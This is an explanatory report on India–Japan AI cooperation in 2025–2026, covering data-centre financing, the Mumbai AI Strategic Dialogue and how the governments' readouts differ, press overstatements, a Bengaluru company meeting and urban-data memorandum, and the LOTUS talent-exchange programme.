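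The largest published sums connected with the list are investments in data centres rather than aid. The Japan ICT Fund (JICT) is a company set up under a 2015 law to help Japanese communications businesses expand abroad. In October 2022 Japan's communications minister approved its support for a data centre in India, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Approval for JICT's Decision on Project Support* (2022). The ministry's Japanese summary sheet lists support of up to $86 million, alongside investment from the Japanese companies NTT and Tokyo Century. The money goes through a holding company in Singapore to an Indian company, NAV2, whose name probably refers to Navi Mumbai, the city across the harbour from Mumbai.

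*Approval of Support Decision for Eligible Projects* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that in May 2024 the minister approved up to $91.2 million more for an expansion with NTT. Together the two decisions allow the fund to invest up to $177 million. The reason given was that data centres are expensive and take a long time to repay, so private investors may want a public partner. The fund expects a return and wants the investment to make Japanese companies more competitive.

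NTT and its partners provide land, buildings, power, backup power, cooling and racks, and sell space and services to other technology companies, some of which bring their own equipment. The summary sheet does not mention AI. Tenants could train a model there or run an ordinary payroll system, so the entry belongs in an AI programme mainly because AI needs data centres.

The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) has also financed NTT's data centres in India, although MOFA's outline doesn't mention this. In April 2024 it agreed to lend ₹10.2 billion, about $122 million, for one in Maharashtra, according to Proximo's *JBIC finances NTT Group's data centre project in India* (2024). A year later it offered up to ₹13 billion more for centres in Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu, with Japanese commercial banks providing the rest of a ₹21.7 billion package, according to Proximo's *JBIC supports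 NTT's Indian data centre projects* (2025). Some of this money may be for the site that the ICT fund supports, so the loans can't reliably be counted as separate projects. MOFA's outline also doesn't give the stage of construction and refers only to support for "development and operation".

### METI's plans for language models

METI's entry is the least developed of the six. The outline lists "facilitation of projects toward cooperation" in developing LLMs, which falls well short of a commitment to develop one. METI would set up places for universities and companies to exchange ideas, and work towards trustworthy AI. MOFA named no model, developer or supply of computing power. The wording had hardly changed since August.

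The idea may still suit both countries. India has many languages with little digital text, and Japan has companies that want models for particular industries. But someone has to choose a problem, share data and pay for the computing. The first formal steps focused more on bringing companies together. In February 2026 the two governments planned a memorandum on business support and internships, according to Adnkronos' *Japan, India to Sign MOU on AI Cooperation* (2026). A July memorandum listed by India's Ministry of External Affairs added matchmaking, webinars and access to computing for joint projects.

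## The government talks in Mumbai, 21 April 2026

The first round of the Dialogue began in Mumbai at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 21 April 2026. It gave officials from both countries a chance to discuss projects like these in person. Neither government seems to have published an agenda, a transcript or a list of delegates. The public accounts are the two governments' own summaries, called readouts, and news stories that mostly rework the Indian readout.

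Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dated its English readout 22 April. India's Ministry of External Affairs posted its release the same day, with a Mumbai dateline of 21 April. The release has four short paragraphs and was translated into Indian languages, including Gujarati and Marathi. The Marathi version is titled *पहिली भारत-जपान कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता (AI) धोरणात्मक चर्चा (21 एप्रिल 2026)* (2026), roughly "First India–Japan AI Strategic Dialogue". The Statesman's *India, Japan to intensify cooperation in AI to attain national goals* reproduced most of the English text almost word for word. ThePrint carried nearly all of it, including the last paragraph, which The Statesman left out.

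### Who met and what they discussed

MOFA gives the fuller account of the session. Hanada, the Japanese chair, welcomed India's decision to host and recalled the foreign ministers' agreement in January. He said Japan wanted the talks because countries were competing harder over AI and other advanced technologies, which made it more important to work with India, "a key Global South partner". The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

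The two sides next described their foreign policies on AI "in light of the current geopolitical situation". They talked about working together at the United Nations, at the international AI summits and in other countries. They then discussed bilateral cooperation and where it should go next, and officials presented specific projects on AI for industry, the movement of skilled workers and AI governance. The two sides agreed to keep talking.

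In MOFA's account, foreign policy therefore came before the projects, as one would expect of talks run by two foreign ministries, since MeitY and METI already had their own joint working group. MOFA didn't give a finishing time, so it's unclear whether the officials met for a morning or a whole day.

The public record of the Mumbai session contains no separate Indian position, only points that the two delegations discussed or shared. MOFA summarised Hanada's opening remarks but not those of Shukla, the Indian chair, and MEA attributed everything to "both sides".

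Neither ministry named the other bodies that attended. MOFA referred to "relevant ministries and agencies", and MEA to "stakeholder" ministries, departments and agencies from both governments. The most likely Japanese participants are METI, the education and science ministry, the communications ministry and JICA, because MOFA's August 2025 launch sheet had made each of them responsible for part of JAI. MeitY is the obvious candidate on the Indian side. The chairs couldn't commit other ministries' money, so a meeting that included METI and MeitY could achieve more than one without them. In January MOFA had promised broad participation, but the readouts don't show how broad it was.

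MEA's release gives Hanada a cyber security title, while MOFA's readout places him in the Economic Bureau. These can't be two names for one job, because MOFA's cyber security work belongs to a different part of the ministry. Jiji Press' *Japan Foreign Ministry Sets Up Cyber Security Policy Division* (2026) reported in September that the new division was in the Foreign Policy Bureau and that its predecessor had been merged into the National Security Policy Division. Hanada probably held both posts at once. A 2024 MOFA personnel notice lists an official of similar rank who covered the Middle East and Africa, international cooperation and global issues together.

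MEA may simply have chosen the title that matched its own chair's. It shortened Shukla's post to "Cyber Diplomacy", while MOFA gave the full title, which includes e-governance and information technology. Neither readout mentions cyber security as a subject of the talks, though a reader of the Indian release could easily mistake the Dialogue for a meeting of cyber specialists.

### How the two readouts compare

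| Point | MEA | MOFA |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and places | 21 April, Mumbai | 21 and 22 April, Mumbai and Bengaluru |
| Companies | A "component" with the AI industry, without a date or place | A separate session in Bengaluru on 22 April |
| Technology | "The entire AI stack", with AI for industry as one aim | Projects on AI for industry |
| National policies | "Enhancing policy convergence" | An exchange of views on each side's foreign policy on AI |
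| Skilled workers | Ways to strengthen international mobility | Projects on mobility |
| Joint research | Ways to expand it | No mention |
| AI governance | International cooperation on governance and policy | Projects on governance |
| International bodies | "Multilateral fora" | The United Nations and AI summits |
| Third countries | No mention | Talks on AI cooperation there |
| Geopolitics | No mention | Growing competition and the "current strategic environment" |
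| Next round | In Japan, without a date | Further talks, without a place or date |

These differences are mostly in emphasis. A ministry may leave a topic out of a readout because it's awkward, because the other side raised it, or because nobody at home will be interested, so an omission is weak evidence of disagreement. The safest conclusions concern the subjects both ministries publicised: AI for industry, the mobility of skilled workers, governance, and cooperation in international bodies.

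MEA wrote of "AI solutions in industrial domains" and MOFA of "AI solutions in the industrial domain", which are similar enough to suggest that the two sides had agreed some of the wording. The emphasis differs slightly from January, when the AI solutions on MOFA's list were data platforms for city transport and forestry. The officials may have presented newer projects in Mumbai, or they may have used "industrial" loosely enough to cover the old ones.

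MEA's "entire AI stack" is the broadest claim in either text, and it probably describes the scope of the relationship better than it describes the day's agenda. Chips, data centres, data, models and applications would take a long time to discuss seriously, and the two governments discuss chips mainly in their economic security talks. MOFA's summary of the Mumbai session gives examples only from industrial applications, skilled workers and governance, and mentions large language models only in its account of the company meeting the next day. The examples aren't a complete list, so officials may well have touched on the other layers, but there is no sign that they discussed them in depth.

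"Policy convergence" is even vaguer. It could mean similar laws, similar technical standards or only similar speeches at the United Nations. MEA's translations suggest a mild meaning. The Marathi text has a phrase close to "harmony between policies", and the Gujarati has "policy coordination". MEA also listed convergence as an aim of cooperation, not as something the officials had negotiated. MOFA used no equivalent phrase.

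The two ministries also described the AI they want differently. Hanada spoke of a "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI ecosystem, a phrase that MOFA's January outline links to the Hiroshima AI Process, while MEA wanted one that was "robust, innovative and trustworthy". India's wording puts more emphasis on innovation and less on safety than Japan's. This fits the general direction of Indian policy, though a few adjectives in a press release are weak evidence.

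The two ministries' accounts differ most clearly on geopolitics. MOFA mentioned it three times, in Hanada's remarks on competition, in the discussion of foreign policy and in the closing paragraph, but named no country. MEA left it out and described the talks as being about technology, research and people. Indian negotiators were in Washington for trade talks from 20 to 24 April, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics. MEA may have wanted to avoid publicising a partnership that week that some people saw as a hedge against American technology. It may equally have thought the subject unnecessary in a four-paragraph release.

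Third countries also appear only in MOFA's text, which is more surprising because India itself hoped to take AI tools that work at home to other developing countries. Working together in third countries could mean, for example, that Japan helps pay for an Indian-built system in Africa. MOFA gave no example and did not record any agreement on which countries or projects to start with.

The ministries also differed on what the Dialogue included. MOFA counted the company session in Bengaluru as part of it. MEA dated the Dialogue to 21 April in Mumbai and said it "included a component" with industry, which could suggest that companies joined the officials there. The component was most likely the Bengaluru session, since MOFA mentions only ministries and agencies in Mumbai and MEA posted its release on the day the companies met.

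The memorandum that two companies signed in Bengaluru counts as partly a result of the Dialogue only if the Dialogue covered both days. At the Mumbai meeting, the officials agreed only to meet again.

### What the officials agreed

Both ministries reported that the two sides agreed to continue their discussions under the Dialogue, which MOFA said was "to advance collaboration and cooperation in various fields". Only MEA added that the next round would take place in Japan, "at mutually convenient dates". There is no reason to doubt the venue, as hosts normally alternate in talks of this kind.

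MEA also reported that both countries "reaffirmed their commitment" to face the next decade's challenges and opportunities in AI together. This is a statement of goodwill, and it would be difficult to say what either government would have to do to break it. Neither readout contains:

- a joint text
- a budget
- a deadline for any project
- a date for the next session
- the name of any project that officials presented

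The most surprising omission is the names of the projects. The officials introduced projects to each other, which made existing work visible to those in the room, but the public did not learn which projects they were. On priorities, the Dialogue's other task, MOFA reported a discussion about "the direction of further cooperation" but no resulting list. The two ministries may have an unpublished one. Diplomats often keep such papers private, especially at a first meeting, when they may want to consult their own governments before promising anything.

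In their July 2026 statement on AI, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Indian and Japanese prime ministers welcomed the "discussions" at the first Dialogue, while in the same passage they welcomed the "deliberations and outcomes" of the AI summit in New Delhi.

### Claims that the press added

Most reports of the session were based on the MEA's release, and some reporters added their own details to its general wording. Other outlets then repeated these details as if officials had agreed to them.

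The best example is the "global benchmark for Human-Centric AI". It comes from the last sentence of the ANI story in The Tribune, where the agency gave its own view of the partnership's aims. Neither government used the phrase or anything close to it. Yet a summary on the news site New Kerala, printed above the same ANI story, said the partnership was committing to set such a benchmark. India Today NE's *India, Japan launch first AI strategic dialogue to deepen tech partnership* (2026) attributed a similar idea to officials, who had supposedly "indicated" that the two countries could help shape global standards. The outlet probably worked from ANI's story, because it repeated the mistake about Kishida and cut off one of MEA's sentences at the same point.

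The India Brand Equity Foundation (IBEF), a trust that India's commerce ministry set up to promote the country's business, had repeated the idea by 24 April. IBEF's *India and Japan hold first AI Strategic Dialogue in Mumbai* (2026) found in the talks "a shared commitment to shaping global standards". It also listed research institutions among the participants, though neither readout mentions any. IBEF warned readers that it had relied on secondary sources, but its government connection could make the page look more official than it is.

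Similarly, ANI took "policy convergence" to mean that the two countries would make their AI rules compatible, and India Today NE then reported this as MEA's own position. The release doesn't support that interpretation. Making the rules compatible would be a major commitment involving ministries and parliaments well beyond the Dialogue.

Neither readout of the Mumbai session mentions healthcare, so the session isn't evidence that the two governments chose it as a focus. The Free Press Journal's *India & Japan Hold First-Ever AI Strategic Dialogue In Mumbai* (2026) introduced healthcare when it quoted MEA on "industrial domains" and explained that "in plain terms" this meant supply chains, factories and healthcare systems. That is a reasonable guess about the wider partnership, since MOFA noted in August 2025 that healthcare is one of the areas in which India's government wants to use AI.

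Some press reports made the talks sound firmer or more important than they were. MEA wrote that the Dialogue "explored avenues" to expand joint research, but ANI reported that both nations had committed to expanding it. ANI also called the meeting "high-level", and the news agency PTI, in the story ThePrint carried, wrote of "top officials". Both descriptions overstate the rank of the two chairs.

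*India-Japan AI strategic dialogue*, a lawyers' commentary by Bharti and Singh on the website Bar & Bench, combined the two readouts and so gave a fuller picture than most news reports. But it put "trusted key global south partner" in quotation marks, although MOFA had not written "trusted". It also presented the phrase as a description of how India appears "across the globe", when it was one Japanese official's view of India's importance to Japan.

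India's state radio avoided these problems by staying close to the release. News On AIR's *India-Japan hold first Artificial Intelligence Strategic Dialogue in Mumbai* (2026) didn't add a benchmark, a mention of healthcare or any new commitments. But it left out the plan to meet again in Japan, which was the most definite thing the two sides had agreed on.

### The Institute of Geoeconomics' assessment

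In May 2026 Manish Sharma gave the session a largely favourable review in a wider account of India–Japan relations for the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank. Several agreements from the August 2025 summit had led to their first working meetings in April, which Sharma saw as a shift from diplomatic agreements to institutions. He thought the Mumbai session had given the AI talks "a structured working agenda".

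Sharma listed the agenda as large language models, joint research, exchanges between industry and universities, and data centres in India. The list closely matches the aims that Modi and Ishiba gave JAI at their August 2025 summit, but only joint research appears in either government's account of the Mumbai session. Sharma may have had other information, but he more likely took the list from the summit. If so, it shows what the Dialogue was supposed to cover rather than what officials had put on its working agenda.

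"Institution" is also a little generous for the AI talks, since the two foreign ministries had met once and promised to meet again. Sharma noted that MOFA had opened a separate India division on 1 April, which may help with the follow-up, but neither ministry announced a secretariat, a fixed membership or a schedule for the Dialogue. Sharma's own description makes the joint working group on critical minerals look more solid. It has a list of minerals to cover, from rare earths to nickel, and a working plant to refer to, Toyota Tsusho's rare earth refinery in Andhra Pradesh. Sharma could not name a comparable AI project for the Dialogue to build on.

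He was aware of the weakness and cautious about first meetings, saying the following twelve months would show whether they led to actual projects and contracts. Trade between the two countries was still about $18.5 billion a year, which he considered modest compared with India's trade with the United States or the European Union. He wanted both countries to help finance mineral processing plants, just as he wanted the AI talks to lead to joint research projects.

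Joint research is a sensible test, partly because, unlike "policy convergence", it involves named institutions, a grant and eventually published work that outsiders can check. It is also a demanding test for the two chairs, who have no known research fund. New projects would probably have to come from science agencies, and Japan's education and science ministry was already responsible for joint research with India before the Dialogue existed. Sharma's twelve months end around May 2027.

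## The company meeting in Bengaluru, 22 April 2026

AI companies from both countries met in Bengaluru at 10 a.m. the next day, for what the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan called a networking session. They presented their work on language models and their AI tools for businesses and social problems, then discussed how they might work together. Two of the organisations there signed a memorandum. The ministry didn't report how many people came or who proposed what. It named seven Japanese companies and two Indian ones, and added "and others" to both lists.

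### Who came from Japan

EdgeCortix and Aeterlink make hardware. EdgeCortix designs low-power chips that run AI models inside machines such as robots and cameras, so data doesn't have to be sent to a data centre. Aeterlink sends electricity through the air to small sensors in factories and buildings, so they don't need wiring or battery changes. Aeterlink's first publicised Indian deal came after the meeting. It was a memorandum with the company Softdel on introducing "physical AI", meaning AI that senses or controls things in the physical world, in India. The memorandum appears in a list of business agreements that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued for the July 2026 summit.

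HIGHRESO rents out GPUs over the internet from data centres in Japan. The July list includes two HIGHRESO memoranda on possible cooperation in computing, one of them for education and research, but doesn't name an Indian partner for either.

Tier IV leads the development of Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles. I'mbesideyou's software analyses video of people talking, including their faces and voices, for clues to how they feel. The equivalent list from August 2025 by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows that I'mbesideyou was already working with IIT Hyderabad to prevent suicide among students. The list gives no results. This use of AI needs unusually careful testing, because a student whom the software wrongly marks as safe may not get help.

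Fujitsu Research of India, a research arm of the computer company Fujitsu, was the only one of the seven that belonged to a large, long-established group. By August 2025 Fujitsu had a joint research agreement with the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru on AI and high-performance computing. By July 2026 it had added one with IIT Delhi on disinformation and the security of AI systems.

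The seventh company was ONESTRUCTION, a start-up from Tottori in western Japan that handles construction data.

Neither list of agreements includes EdgeCortix or Tier IV. Their absence is weak evidence that they had no business in India, because the lists mainly cover signed deals and MOFA withheld 25 of the 170 entries in 2025.

### What kind of cooperation the list suggests

The two Indian companies that MOFA named, BharatGen and Sarvam, both develop language models, while most of the Japanese companies sell infrastructure that models run on or products and services used with them. This complicates the slogan about Indian talent and Japanese hardware.

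HIGHRESO could rent computing power to a company that trains models. EdgeCortix, whose business is roughly cheap, efficient chips for devices, could supply a company that wants its voice assistant to work in a village with a poor connection. MOFA didn't report any such deal, though, and American cloud and chip companies would compete hard for the same customers.

The session also partly fits METI's plan for exchanges on language models, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (MOFA) listed in its January outline. However, none of the Japanese companies that MOFA named is mainly a language-model developer. Preferred Networks, which builds such models, had signed a memorandum with Sarvam by July. It may have been among the "others" in Bengaluru, or the two companies may have met some other way, so it is unclear whether the session led to the agreement.

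MOFA also didn't list the biggest Japanese companies in this field, such as Tokyo Electron, FANUC and NTT, which already have the money and contacts to do business in India without a networking session. A start-up gains more from an introduction and can often agree to a small trial without months of internal approvals, but it can't pay for a data centre or a chip plant. So the session looks more like export help for smaller specialist companies than an attempt to reduce either country's dependence on American chips and models.

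METI and MeitY apparently want more meetings of this kind. The matchmaking in their AI memorandum includes regular forums and networking events, according to *MeitY India AI － 経産省 日印AI協力覚書（MoC）の概要*, a summary from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### The ONESTRUCTION–DataKaveri memorandum

ONESTRUCTION signed its memorandum with DataKaveri Systems, which operates the India Urban Data Exchange (IUDX), a system for sharing city data. DataKaveri is the commercial arm of IISc's Centre of Data for Public Good. The signing took place at IISc, in front of officials from METI, MOFA and MEA, according to Rediff's *Japan's Onestruction, IISc Join Hands For Urban Data Exchange* (2026), which reported a statement from the institute. The two companies agreed to:

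- explore connecting ONESTRUCTION's type of construction data to the exchange
- work together on uses of AI in cities and infrastructure
- look for funding and development opportunities from the two countries

The last item suggests they did not yet have the money for a joint project. The published accounts don't include a city, a budget or a deadline.

ONESTRUCTION's announcement, translated in Washinmura's *ONESTRUCTION Signs MOU with Developers of India's Urban Data Exchange (IUDX)* (2026), also lists the Centre of Data for Public Good as a party to the memorandum, while MOFA mentions only DataKaveri. IISc had already worked with JICA on the Bengaluru and Telangana data platforms, so the memorandum linked a new Japanese company to an Indian institution that already had close ties with Japan.

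### How the India Urban Data Exchange works

The exchange began in 2018, when IISc researchers started working with the Indian housing ministry's Smart Cities Mission, a programme to modernise selected cities. *Data in Service* (2025), an article in IISc's magazine Kernel, describes two pilots. One planned better routes for rubbish trucks in Varanasi. The other combined streetlight data from Pune with police records and other data to suggest safer walking routes at night.

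The researchers first considered building a platform to connect sensors, but they found that data from different cities was incompatible. Two companies' air-quality sensors might record the same pollution in different formats, and there was no agreed way to share the readings safely. They decided to build a layer between the organisations that hold data and the applications that need it.

Bureau of Indian Standards' *Unified Data Exchange Part 1 Architecture* (2021), a national standard, sets out how this sort of exchange works. Suppose a developer is building a flood-warning app and a city's drainage department has sensors that measure water levels:

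1. The drainage department, as the data owner, adds an entry to the exchange's catalogue. The entry describes the data, its format and how to request it. It works like a card in a library catalogue, so the readings themselves stay on a separate server.
2. The department sets the rules for access. These cover who may use the data, which parts they may use and for how long, according to a presentation by IUDX (2021).
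3. The developer finds the entry by searching for a place, a word or a type of data.
4. The app asks for permission. An authorisation service checks the department's rules and, if they allow it, issues a token, which is a digital pass with an expiry date. If the rules don't settle the matter, the exchange can ask the department to decide.
5. The app shows the token to the server that holds the readings. The server checks it and sends the data.

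The exchange logs the tokens, and the department can withdraw its consent later. The department can also keep the readings on its own server and send them straight to the app, as IUDX explains in a technical article. This helps when a department is nervous about giving a copy to anyone else. Voice&Data's *IUDX and the Transformational Role of Data in Urban Sectors* reports that the servers also convert data into a common format on the way, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite the app for every city.

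None of these steps requires AI, but the exchange supplies data to AI systems that other people build, such as a flood-prediction system in Pune that combines elevation maps, street maps, dam levels, and readings from weather stations and flood sensors.

IISc said in its April statement that the exchange was in 55 cities, while its magazine had reported 56 a year earlier. Both figures count cities where the institute has installed the software, but a city that has it may share very little data through it. DataKaveri now also uses the name Intelligent Universal Data Exchange, because the same approach works for farming and health data.

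### What construction data could add

ONESTRUCTION works with building information modelling (BIM). A BIM file is a 3D model of a building that includes facts about each part, such as a door's width, its maker and how long it can hold back a fire. Architects, engineers and builders often use different software, so they need a common file format. The main open format is Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), and ONESTRUCTION's OpenAEC Suite is built around it, according to Tech Observer's *ONESTRUCTION, DataKaveri Sign MoU for Urban Data Exchange*.

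The start-up was founded in 2020 and is still small. A week before the signing, it announced that it had raised ¥910 million (roughly $6 million), according to Washinmura's *ONESTRUCTION Secures 910 Million JPY in Funding* (2026). Nishioka and Sasagawa, in *What is BIM?*, present international standards as the start-up's way of competing with the big software companies. That strategy makes India a natural market to try, since a tool built on an open format needs fewer changes for each new country.

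ONESTRUCTION developed a small open-weight language model to produce first drafts of Information Delivery Specifications (IDS), because writing them takes specialist knowledge. An IDS is a machine-readable checklist in which a client states what facts a building model must contain, such as a fire rating for every fire door. Software can then check the building model against the checklist.

The company also helped create a test for this task, with 166 examples in Japanese and English. *Ishigaki-IDS-Bench* (2026) reports that the best of ten general models, Claude Opus 4.5, passed the content check on 33.1 per cent of them. *Ishigaki-IDS* (2026) reports that ONESTRUCTION's own model passed the audit on 65.1 per cent, and that six practitioners who tried it finished their work in less than half the usual time. These are good results for a small model, but the company trained it for this exact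 job, six people is a tiny trial, and much stronger general models have come out since. A file can also pass the audit and still specify the wrong thing, so an expert has to review every draft.

METI, whose officials watched the signing, had already helped pay for that model through GENIAC, its programme for Japanese developers of generative AI.

The flood app is one example of what the two companies might build. Sensors and elevation maps can show roughly where water will collect. Building models could add the height of each ground floor, the entrances to basements and the layout of the drains, so that the app could warn people in the buildings that the water will probably reach first. A simpler tool could show a road crew where the pipes and cables are before it starts digging. These are only illustrations, as neither company has said which application it would try first.

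The harder problem may be getting data for an exchange to share. IISc said in its statement that construction data is among the least digitised in cities worldwide, and that floor plans, utility layouts and repair records often disappear or become inaccessible when a project ends.

Permission is also harder to settle than for a bus feed, where the operator can decide alone. An architect may have drawn the building, a contractor changed it, a developer paid for it and hundreds of families moved in. The companies would have to settle who counts as the data owner, and the national standard leaves licensing terms to the people involved. Floor plans are also sensitive because burglars could use them. DataKaveri partly addresses this with "secure enclaves", protected computing areas where a user can analyse sensitive data and take away only the results. A planner could then count the basement flats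 in a flood zone without seeing anyone's floor plan.

### Since the signing

In June 2026 METI and its technology funding agency, NEDO, chose ONESTRUCTION for another round of GENIAC, according to Washinmura's *ONESTRUCTION Selected for GENIAC Phase 4 to Develop Construction-Specific AI Model* (2026). The company plans to develop a model that turns drawings into 3D building data. This model could matter more to the Indian project than the checklist model, because many older buildings have drawings but no BIM file. It would first have to work on Indian drawings, which may follow different conventions from Japanese ones.

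Little has been reported about the memorandum. It isn't on MOFA's July list of business agreements, perhaps because the companies had signed it before the summit. By early December, neither company seems to have announced a pilot city, a joint product or funding for the work.

ONESTRUCTION signed a second Indian memorandum on 10 November, with the start-up Sustainability Leaders Odisha, in the eastern city of Bhubaneswar. webindia123's *Odisha strengthens startup ties with Japan* (2026) traces that agreement to a Japanese delegation's visit in July and doesn't mention DataKaveri or the Dialogue. The company is evidently still looking for partners in India, but it found this one through a trade delegation from its home prefecture, Tottori.

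## Moving AI specialists and researchers between the two countries

The movement of skilled workers was one of the few subjects that both ministries reported from the Mumbai talks, but neither announced a new target. The existing target for AI came from the January 2026 ministers' meeting, where Motegi said Japan would invite 500 highly skilled AI professionals from India by 2030. That is very few people for two countries of this size, and a fellowship programme that Japan already runs could meet it in about three years.

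### Whom the target of 500 covers

At first, only Japan made the promise. Motegi made it and Jaishankar welcomed it, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-India Relations* (2026), so India did not commit to finding or paying for anyone. Takaichi and Modi jointly reaffirmed the goal in July, according to the ministry's *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*. Neither text defines a highly skilled AI professional or sets a minimum stay or a budget.

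The wording suggests research visits more than jobs. Motegi said the purpose was joint research. The Japanese-language summary of the July statement by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses *shōhei*, which means inviting someone as a guest. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government body that funds research, uses the same word for the Indian students it brings to Japan on fellowships. The summary covers jobs at Japanese companies in a separate sentence. A visitor who later took a job in Japan would presumably still count.

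JST will probably pay for many of the 500, because Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed JST's exchange programmes as the main human resources projects in the January outline. In that case, Japan would cover living costs, and Indian universities would often have to pay the air fare.

Neither government seems to have published a count of arrivals by early December 2026. Counting them would be difficult without a definition of "professional". It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers a doctoral student who spends three months in a Kyoto laboratory.

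The target of 500 people comes to 100 a year if spread evenly over 2026 to 2030. All 500 would be about 0.12 per cent of the 420,000 AI workers that Kurihara and Kaur count in India. They would fill only 0.4 per cent of Japan's shortage of core AI specialists, which METI puts at about 124,000, according to the Chinese newspaper Time Weekly. Five hundred good researchers could still matter a lot to the laboratories that host them, and the target makes more sense as research policy than as immigration policy.

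### The plan to exchange 500,000 people

The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Action Plan for Japan-India Human Resource Exchange and Cooperation*, which dates from the Tokyo summit of August 2025, gives a far larger number, an "aspirational target" of exchanging more than 500,000 people in both directions over five years. These would include 50,000 "skilled personnel and potential talents" going from India to Japan.

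The 500,000 figure includes people whom Japanese companies hire locally in India, along with trainees and students, according to a note in the Japanese summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An engineer in Chennai who joins a Japanese carmaker there could therefore count towards the total without leaving the city.

The 50,000 is closer to a migration target, but it covers much more than AI. The plan includes English-language teaching assistants, technical interns and workers on Japan's Specified Skilled Worker visa, which is for sectors short of labour, such as elderly care. India's foreign ministry called the 50,000 "skilled and semi-skilled", according to Lokmat Times' *Japan will take 50,000 "skilled and semi-skilled personnel" from India* (2025). Nation Thailand's *Japan to pour US$68bn into AI, chips and start-ups in India* reported that about 25,000 skilled Indians had come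 to Japan for work, study or training in the previous five years. The plan would therefore roughly double the flow, if the two figures count the same kinds of people.

AI appears in the plan mainly as one of the fields in which Japanese companies would send missions to Indian universities to tell students about jobs. The plan gives no separate figure for AI. The later 500 would make up 1 per cent of the 50,000 if the governments count them towards that total.

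MOFA and MEA are in charge of carrying out the plan, and officials at director-general or joint secretary level are supposed to review it every year. That is about the rank of the two chairs in Mumbai. The foreign ministries already had a place to discuss worker mobility before the Dialogue began, and it isn't clear how they divide the subject between the annual review and the Dialogue.

### LOTUS and ASPIRE

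The India-Japan Circulation of Talented Youths in Science Programme (LOTUS) could meet the target. It pays for master's students, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at Indian universities to work in Japanese laboratories. Participants must be 40 or younger but don't have to be Indian citizens. They stay enrolled or employed at their Indian universities, and professors in both countries supervise them.

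JST started LOTUS in 2024 with a trial round that took applications for one month and was paid for from the JST president's discretionary budget. The programme has grown quickly since. The figures below come from JST's *Bringing young talent from India to Japan* (2025), *インド若手科学頭脳循環プログラム（LOTUS プログラム）2025年度公募における交流計画の採択について* (2025) and *Open call for applications* (2026).

| Round | Applications | Selected | Share selected |
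|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | 149 | 55 | 37% |
| 2025 | 621 | 300 | 48% |
| 2026 | about 1,600 | about 1,000 (planned) | about 63% |

Places on LOTUS have grown faster than applications, so it has become easier to get into. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the trial had room for very few people, but it suggests that money is no longer the main limit on how many people take part.

Japan may well intend to keep Motegi's promise by expanding LOTUS, which covers seven fields, from biotechnology to semiconductors. AI, information science and intelligent robotics together accounted for 21 per cent of the 2026 proposals, behind materials at 32 per cent. If JST selects in the same proportions, about 210 of the 1,000 people will work in that group of fields, and three rounds of this size would bring in more than 500 such people. Japan could then claim to have met its target only if it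 counts students as professionals.

JST's *LOTUS Programme FY2026 Call Overview* (2026) divides the 2026 programme into two types. LOTUS Basic lasts up to 12 months and is meant to start a collaboration. It provides ¥240,000 a month for living costs, about ₹140,000 at JST's exchange rate, and ¥500,000 a year for materials, travel within Japan and lodging for the Indian supervisor. LOTUS-ASPIRE lasts up to 36 months and provides the same living allowance, but its research money is ¥1.5 million a year and can also pay for researchers and students in Japan to travel. JST evaluates the results of LOTUS-ASPIRE research when the project ends.

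A year on LOTUS Basic therefore costs JST at most ¥3.38 million per person, excluding the host institution's overheads. Bringing over all 500 AI specialists for a year each would cost about ¥1.7 billion, or a little over $11 million.

The second type is named after ASPIRE, a larger Japanese programme for joint research. JST set up ASPIRE because Japan's presence in international research was declining, and used it to connect leading researchers in Japan with those in other scientifically advanced countries, mainly in Europe and North America. JST added India in March 2026, when it announced a new type of grant for inviting researchers, according to its *先端国際共同研究推進事業（ASPIRE）招へい型（インド）およびインド若手科学頭脳循環プログラム（LOTUS Programme）における2026年度提案募集の開始について* (2026). MOFA had listed ASPIRE among its AI projects with India two months earlier, before any Indian university could take part in this way.

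The 2026 round ran late. JST had planned to announce the results in late August and begin support in October, but on 28 August it published a notice changing the date (JST, 2026). On 7 November, India Education Diary's *IIIT-Delhi's Dr. Richa Gupta Awarded Research Grant Under Japan's JST LOTUS 2026* (2026) reported an award to a design researcher in Delhi. The figure of 1,000 is still a plan, and fewer people may travel.

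### SICORP and AI-ENGAGE

The other two programmes on MOFA's list pay for research projects, and any movement of people is a by-product. SICORP, the Strategic International Collaborative Research Program, funds projects through calls for proposals that JST runs jointly with a funding agency in the partner country. In July 2026, for example, JST and the National Research Council Canada invited proposals on AI and robotics for farming, with a deadline of 30 November, according to fundsforNGOs' *Grants to Improve Agricultural Productivity and Resilience (Japan)* (2026). MOFA has listed Japanese–Indian research under SICORP since August 2025, but without giving a topic, budget or number of projects.

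AI-ENGAGE also involves the United States and Australia. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (MOFA) describes its subject as emerging technologies in agriculture, which is wider than AI. MOFA's outlines do not include the number of Indian researchers the programme has brought to Japan or the length of their stays. Of the four programmes, therefore, only LOTUS and its ASPIRE version can be used to track progress towards the 500.

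### From IIT Bombay to Fujitsu

Ashwin Aravind's career shows how a LOTUS fellowship can lead to a job. Aravind trained as an electrical engineer in Kerala and worked for a tyre manufacturer before returning to university for a master's degree and a doctorate at IIT Bombay. Aravind's research there was on the mathematics of control, which is used to keep machines such as robots behaving as intended when conditions change. Aravind first visited Japan on a short placement at the Kyushu Institute of Technology under Sakura Science, an older JST exchange scheme.

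A student in India can't apply to LOTUS directly, so the process starts with two professors:

1. A professor in India and one in Japan plan a joint project. In this case they were Debasish Chatterjee of IIT Bombay and Toshiyuki Ohtsuka of Kyoto University.
2. The professor in Japan submits the application to JST.
3. A committee judges the quality of the research and of the student.
4. JST signs a contract with the Japanese university, which handles the money.
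5. The student comes to Japan, for one long stay or several short ones.
6. JST surveys the effects five years after the project ends.

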